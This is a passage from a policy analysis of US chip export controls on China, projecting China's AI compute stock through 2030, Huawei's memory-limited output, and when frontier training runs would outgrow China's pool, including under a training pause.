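Supporters of chip controls can cite the last two comparisons to argue that the controls work because they keep China's compute at a small fraction of America's. Critics can cite the first to argue that the controls cannot stop China from training a frontier-scale model, because it already has enough chips. The numbers support both claims, so the two sides disagree about what the controls are for and how compute turns into capability.

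Anyone who relies on the ratio must assume that what matters is a state's position relative to its rival. That is reasonable for commercial competition, and for a military contest in which each side's AI systems work against the other's. They must also assume that more compute keeps producing better models. Kaplan's view that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need huge amounts of compute supports this second assumption, as do complaints about compute shortages from Chinese developers such as MiniMax.

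The assumption that the leader's advances stay with the leader is harder to defend. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A sevenfold gap in national compute at the end of 2025 had not produced a lag of years. But Chinese developers have reduced the lag partly by training on American models' answers, so it might grow if American companies got better at preventing this.

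The ratio also matters less if the leader slows down. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has announced it will delay the main training phase of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A half-year lead allows a pause of that length, but not one of several years.

People who rely on sufficiency must assume that the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, however capable the rival's models are. A model that could help design a biological weapon would be dangerous even if American labs had a much better one, and a few copies might be enough to do harm. The argument is weaker for uses that need millions of copies, such as automating a large part of an economy.

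The comparison also depends on the state knowing how to train as efficiently as the labs it copies. This is the weakest part of the argument from Anthropic's disclosure. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. A Chinese team without the same methods might need several times 10^26 FLOP to train an equally good model. The low case would still be enough for a run of up to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but would leave little compute for trial and error.

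Better methods spread, however, and they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Nesov guesses that improvements made in 2026 cut it by about a factor of three, so a model as good as Fable 5 would now take 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26. If he is right, a state that learned the new methods could match Fable 5 in 100 days with 33,000 H100e, about 1% of China's working stock. It would need more to match the newer Fable 5.2.

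The evidence favours the critics on whether chip controls can prevent a single large training run. At their present strength, the controls can't prevent China from training a model with as much compute as most of the Claude models of 2026, and probably can't prevent a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's if Beijing makes it a national priority. But a run that large would produce only one model and severely set back the rest of the country's AI industry. The controls do much more to limit how many such projects China can run, how many experiments it can do and how many people and machines can use the results.

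This is a particular problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN discusses the Plan A proposal, under which developers would publish their advances in training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a dangerous model, many more clusters are big enough. Another commenter on the post concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

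Such a run would be hard to find from its power use. At the H100's 1,472 watts of equipment power, 33,000 H100e would draw about 49 megawatts, so inspectors who searched only for gigawatt campuses would miss it. The state could split the chips between two sites that each look like an ordinary data center, or use half as many chips at one site for 200 days.

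## Whether the pool keeps pace with frontier training through 2030

China's owned stock of AI chips could grow from 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to roughly 13 million at the end of 2030, or about 40% a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both rates hold, by the middle of 2027 the largest American run will use more compute than China could devote to a single model, even in a national emergency. But the fivefold trend may already have slowed, and the pool would start to catch up if a law or agreement restricted training by American labs.

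### Surviving chips and new ones

A projection of owned stock adds each year's new chips to those that still work:

next year's stock = surviving stock + legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic output

The estimate should count rented compute separately because it doesn't accumulate. A chip bought in 2027 will probably still work in 2029, but the adversary loses access to rented chips when the contract ends.

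Worn-out chips matter more in a four-year projection than in a count for a single date. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) leaves them out of its count of Nvidia's worldwide stock because they would change the result by only a few percent. But at an assumed loss of 7% a year, a quarter of the chips China owned at the end of 2026 would have failed by the end of 2030.

Chips also stop being useful for the largest runs before they fail. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), developers have trained frontier models on recent chip generations for an average of about four years per generation. The H100 came out in 2022 and the H200 in 2024, so many of the Nvidia chips now in China may be better suited to inference by 2028.

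### Huawei's output after the foreign memory runs out

Huawei's output could fall in 2027. Chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about 43% of the computing power it produced in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile that supplies most of those chips to run out by the end of that year. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory makers, smugglers and slower kinds of memory.

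Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to just under 1 million H100s in 2028, up from about 120,000 in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output, measured the same way, to rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million over the same period. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

Huawei's compute gap with Nvidia comes mainly from memory in 2026, but its processors account for more of the gap by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the arithmetic gap grows to nine times, so Nvidia is still about 100 times ahead. More memory would help Huawei less by then, because its processors would be further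 behind Nvidia's.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation. Little of that gain can come from the manufacturing process, since the next one from its manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of it has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both raise the risk of defects. Huawei also intends to stack processor dies, but the first Ascend chip made that way isn't due until 2030.

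Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth. The chips it could make in 2028 with Chinese HBM would equal 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's output by the same measure.

Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's output, but it would be very expensive. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply. Huawei would then produce about 11 million H100e, only 11% of Nvidia's total. Epoch AI calls this implausible even at $15 a gigabyte, a price at which the memory would cost over $40 billion. At the $4,000 a stack that a Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026, it would cost about $300 billion to $440 billion, depending on stack size.

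In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if Chinese factories could process 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM. Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

Much of the 2030 figure depends on the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI assumes it will have 384 gigabytes of memory and about four times the 8-bit speed of an H100. That would give it three times as much speed per gigabyte as the Ascend 960, which is due in 2027. If Huawei did not improve on the 960's ratio, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100e.

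### Faster forecasts for Chinese memory

The investment research firm Citrini predicts that China will be able to process 1.41 million memory wafers a month by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. CXMT would account for 950,000 of those, up from about 350,000 a month at the end of 2026.

Citrini's forecast is lower than the 2 million in Epoch AI's optimistic case. If 30% of the wafers go to HBM, it would support roughly 8 to 13 million H100e of Huawei chips in 2030. So even if Citrini is right about Chinese memory, Huawei would probably still be far behind Nvidia.

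Even 1.41 million wafers would require many more lithography machines. Citrini thinks Chinese suppliers could provide enough of them after 2028. Tom's Hardware doubts that Chinese machines will produce much memory before the early 2030s, since neither main supplier has delivered a commercial model of the type needed. A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, could restrict sales of foreign machines in the meantime.

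CXMT also has to choose HBM over ordinary memory, even though ordinary memory currently earns it more. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, report that the company had an operating margin of about 70% in early 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory. They expect CXMT to use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, a fifth of its capacity. Epoch AI's projection for Huawei uses these figures, which already allow for government pressure on CXMT to make more HBM.

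CXMT may move sooner. Wccftech, a hardware news site, relays a Korean report that the company plans to give 20% of its output, or about 60,000 wafers, to HBM3. Wang and colleagues don't expect that many wafers until early 2028. If CXMT reached that volume in early 2027, Huawei could reach its projected 2028 output up to a year early.

Better yields would also increase supply. At SK Hynix's yield of about 70%, CXMT would get roughly three times as much working HBM3E from each wafer as it did in October 2026. But tripling the projection for 2028 would count some of that gain twice, because Epoch AI already assumes that yields improve. The memory's quality is also uncertain. According to Popa, one of the people behind the October report said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

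### How policy upset the forecasts for 2026

Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026 is a reason for caution about projections of this kind. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s, 25% would be Huawei's Ascends, and the rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.

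If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, Grunewald's forecast was that China would add 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 H200s. China probably added about 1.54 million H100e, nearly twice the forecast, because Huawei alone made around 880,000 rather than the 200,000 he predicted. But China received only about 40,000 H200s, less than 3% of its new compute. Grunewald may have rated the B300 by its 4-bit speed, as IFP does, which makes it worth 3.8 H100e. His forecast would then be 1.2 million H100e, which is closer to the estimated total, but it would include about 730,000 H200s, which is even further off.

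Grunewald was roughly right about Washington's approvals, which covered almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. The forecast was wrong because Beijing refused to let most of them in. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's latest sales forecast includes no more of these shipments. But Grunewald's forecast could still prove roughly correct, a year late, if Beijing admits the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

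IFP also underestimated Chinese production. In 2025 it projected that all Chinese makers together would produce about 630,000 H100e in 2026, but 1.1 million now seems likely. The Ascend 950PR, which uses no HBM, accounts for 380,000 of that. Epoch AI's projection for 2028 assumes that Huawei will no longer be making chips without HBM by then. Huawei's roadmap supports this assumption, but another product like the 950PR would make the projection too low.

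IFP's scenarios show how much China's access to AI computing power depends on American chip sales. The table gives the computing power of the AI chips that American companies would acquire in 2026 as a multiple of what Chinese companies would acquire. In the middle column, chipmakers produce extra chips for China. In the right-hand column they can't, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for other customers.

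| What reaches China | American lead with extra production | American lead without it |
|---|---|---|
| No American chips | 31× | 31× |
| 4% of American chips, all smuggled | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| Heavy sales by all American chipmakers | 1.6× | 0.9× (China ahead) |

These scenarios assume that Nvidia sells China the B30A, a proposed chip with half the B300's speed. In its later study of the H200, IFP found an American lead of 21 to 49 times with no sales or smuggling. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to between about 1.2 and 6.7 times. The lead is larger if American companies can use the 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips support and the H200 doesn't.

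The United States probably added 24 to 29 million H100e in 2026, or 15 to 19 times what China added. That ratio is a little below IFP's estimate of 21, which uses the same 8-bit measure but assumes no smuggling. Beijing's import policy therefore left the ratio close to what a complete American export ban would have produced.

### A central projection and three alternatives

The table below projects China's owned stock in millions of H100e. It is an illustration based on the evidence above, and nobody has published it in this form.

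| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving stock | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Legal imports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Domestic output | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Owned stock at the end of the year | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 13.5 |
| Rented compute | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The table holds smuggling at the 2026 estimate in H100e, which means fewer smuggled chips each year as the chips get faster. Domestic output in 2027 is about 350,000 H100e from Ascends with Chinese HBM, 200,000 from other makers, and another 380,000 if Huawei repeats its 950PR production. For 2028, the table adds 400,000 H100e from other makers to Epoch AI's figure for Huawei.

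The 2030 figure is the most speculative. It assumes that China has half as many HBM wafers as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, which is close to the tenfold increase that Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT. It also assumes that the Ascend 980 is half as fast as Epoch AI supposes. Huawei's output would then be a quarter of the optimistic case, or about 3.75 million H100e, and other makers would add 1.25 million. If domestic output instead stayed at 1 million a year and smuggling fell by half, China would own only about 7 million H100e at the end of 2030.

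Three changes could make the central projection wrong, and each affects different years:

| Scenario | Owned, end of 2028 | Owned, end of 2030 | Rented, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 6.1 million | 13.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Rentals cut off | 6.1 million | 13.5 million | 0 |
| Chip sales reopened | 13.9 million | 30 million | 1.0 million |
| Memory breakthrough | 7.0 million | 27 million | 1.0 million |

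Cutting off rentals in 2027 would offset nearly all of that year's growth in owned stock, leaving China with access to about 4.6 million H100e at the end of the year, the same as a year earlier. The longer-term effect could be greater, since rented compute can grow as fast as the world's supply of Nvidia chips. If the November 2026 rule failed and rentals doubled every year, they would reach 16 million H100e by the end of 2030, more than the owned stock in the central case.

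In the sales scenario, Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong in 2027, and China buys 5% of Nvidia's output that year and in 2028. Purchases then stay at the 2028 level of 5 million H100e a year. The 5% share is a modest assumption, because China provided about 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. At 26%, China would receive about 26 million H100e in 2028. Sales on either scale would eventually have to include chips faster than the H200, which the January 2026 policy doesn't allow.

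Reopening sales probably wouldn't reduce domestic production much. Supporters of sales argue that American chips would take customers from Huawei. IFP replies that Huawei can't meet demand, and that Beijing can keep demand for Huawei's chips high by restricting foreign ones. China's handling of the H200 supports IFP's second point, though it also shows that permission to sell doesn't guarantee imports.

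The memory breakthrough takes longest to matter because new factories take a long time to build. Domestic output in this scenario is only 2.3 million H100e in 2028 but reaches 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range. Huawei could get more from scarce HBM by pairing less of it with each processor, but it would then need more dies from SMIC.

### When the frontier outgrows the pool

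Suppose the chips China could gather for one model can do *M* frontier training runs at once. Each year the frontier run gets larger and so does the pool. The frontier outgrows the pool after:

years = ln *M* ÷ (ln frontier growth − ln pool growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and growth is the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year. In the high case for the end of 2026, where Beijing treats the project almost as a war effort, the largest group of chips that can train one model performs 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the final run for GPT-6 Astra, so *M* is 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, and the central projection has the pool growing 1.4-fold:

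ln 2 ÷ (ln 5 − ln 1.4) = 0.69 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 0.5 years

The frontier would therefore pass the high case in the middle of 2027. In the middle case, *M* is 0.63 and the formula gives −0.4 years, so the frontier passed that pool a few months before the end of 2026.

If the state could somehow use every working chip it owned, *M* would be 9. The table shows both values of *M* for different rates of frontier growth:

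| Frontier growth per year | Years until crossing, *M* = 2 | Years until crossing, *M* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5× | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 4× | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 3.6× | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 2.5× | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 2× | 1.9 | 6.2 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the historical trend. At any rate in that interval, even all of China's working chips would fall behind frontier training by early 2029.

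The size of the pool has little effect on the crossing date when the frontier grows this fast. Doubling *M* delays the crossing by only half a year at fivefold growth. Estimates of owned stock at the end of 2026 range from 2.6 to 5.3 million H100e, a factor of two, so the combined uncertainty about smuggling and chip ratings moves the date by about six months. At twofold growth, it would move the date by nearly two years.

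If frontier training compute keeps growing at its historical rate, more chips after 2027 would also come too late to make much difference to when it passes the high case. The sales scenario delays this from midsummer to autumn 2027. The memory breakthrough has almost no effect because its extra chips arrive afterward.

### Signs that frontier growth is slowing

Frontier training compute may no longer be growing at the fivefold rate. GPT-6 Astra took only about twice as much compute in 2026 as Grok 4 did in 2025, and most of Anthropic's models in 2026 took less than either. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed models since early 2025.

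The slowdown has come even though the labs have enough chips to train much larger models. They are using those chips to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and serve customers instead. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100e according to Epoch AI. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than four times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, slightly more than all of China owned at the end of 2026. The frontier could therefore jump within months if a lab decided that a giant run was worthwhile.

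Training runs are also nearing a limit on their length. Epoch AI finds that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than nine months are probably not worth the money. Developers would reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

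Money could slow growth later in the decade. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. A lab can grow faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require companies to more than double their spending on AI infrastructure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion.

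If the largest training runs grew 2.5-fold each year, the current rate for new chips, the high case would keep pace with them until early 2028. If they only doubled each year, it would keep pace until late 2028. The working stock as a whole would still exceed a single run beyond 2030, though few of its chips could work together.

### A frontier that stands still

All these crossing times assume that American developers keep building larger models. The heads of some leading labs proposed in 2026 that developers slow down. If a law or an agreement stopped the largest runs from growing while China's stock kept growing, the pool would catch up with the frontier instead of falling behind.

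Under the central projection, with the limit at GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP, the adversary could complete a run of that size in 100 days by autumn 2028 in the middle case and by mid-2030 in the low case. By the end of 2030, it could run seven such jobs at once in the high case. A full project in the middle case, including experiments and failed runs, would take about seven months instead of two years. These dates assume that the usable share stays constant as the stock grows.

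Better training methods could make the dates much earlier. If the threefold efficiency gain that Nesov guessed for 2026 were repeated every year and Chinese developers could copy it, the pool would effectively grow by 3 × 1.4, or about 4.2-fold a year. The middle case could then match GPT-6 Astra after four months, and the low case after nine. Progress would probably slow if the leading labs did fewer experiments, but a limit on FLOP alone would not stop capability from improving on either side.

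A short pause would set governed developers back only slightly. In half a year at the central growth rate, China's pool would grow by about 18%. A longer pause would set them back more, because they would then have to outgrow a larger pool. If frontier growth resumed at fivefold a year, each year of pause would add about 15 months to the time frontier training takes to outgrow the pool, or 19 months at 2.5-fold growth.

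After a partial slowdown in frontier training, the pool would eventually catch up only if frontier compute grew more slowly than the pool. In the central projection, the pool grows by about 40% a year. Reopened chip sales or a memory breakthrough would raise that to about 70%.

This comparison makes a pause look riskier than it may be, because a limit on training wouldn't necessarily stop American companies from building data centers. They would still add tens of millions of H100e a year and could start much larger runs soon after a pause ended. The compute could also go to safety research or running existing models.

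If China joined the agreement, the ungoverned pool would shrink to the chips China managed to hide. One million hidden H100e could in theory perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, three times GPT-6 Astra's final run. Inspectors at chip and memory factories could keep new chips out of that stock, but if 7% of the hidden chips wore out each year, the stock would still take almost ten years to fall by half.
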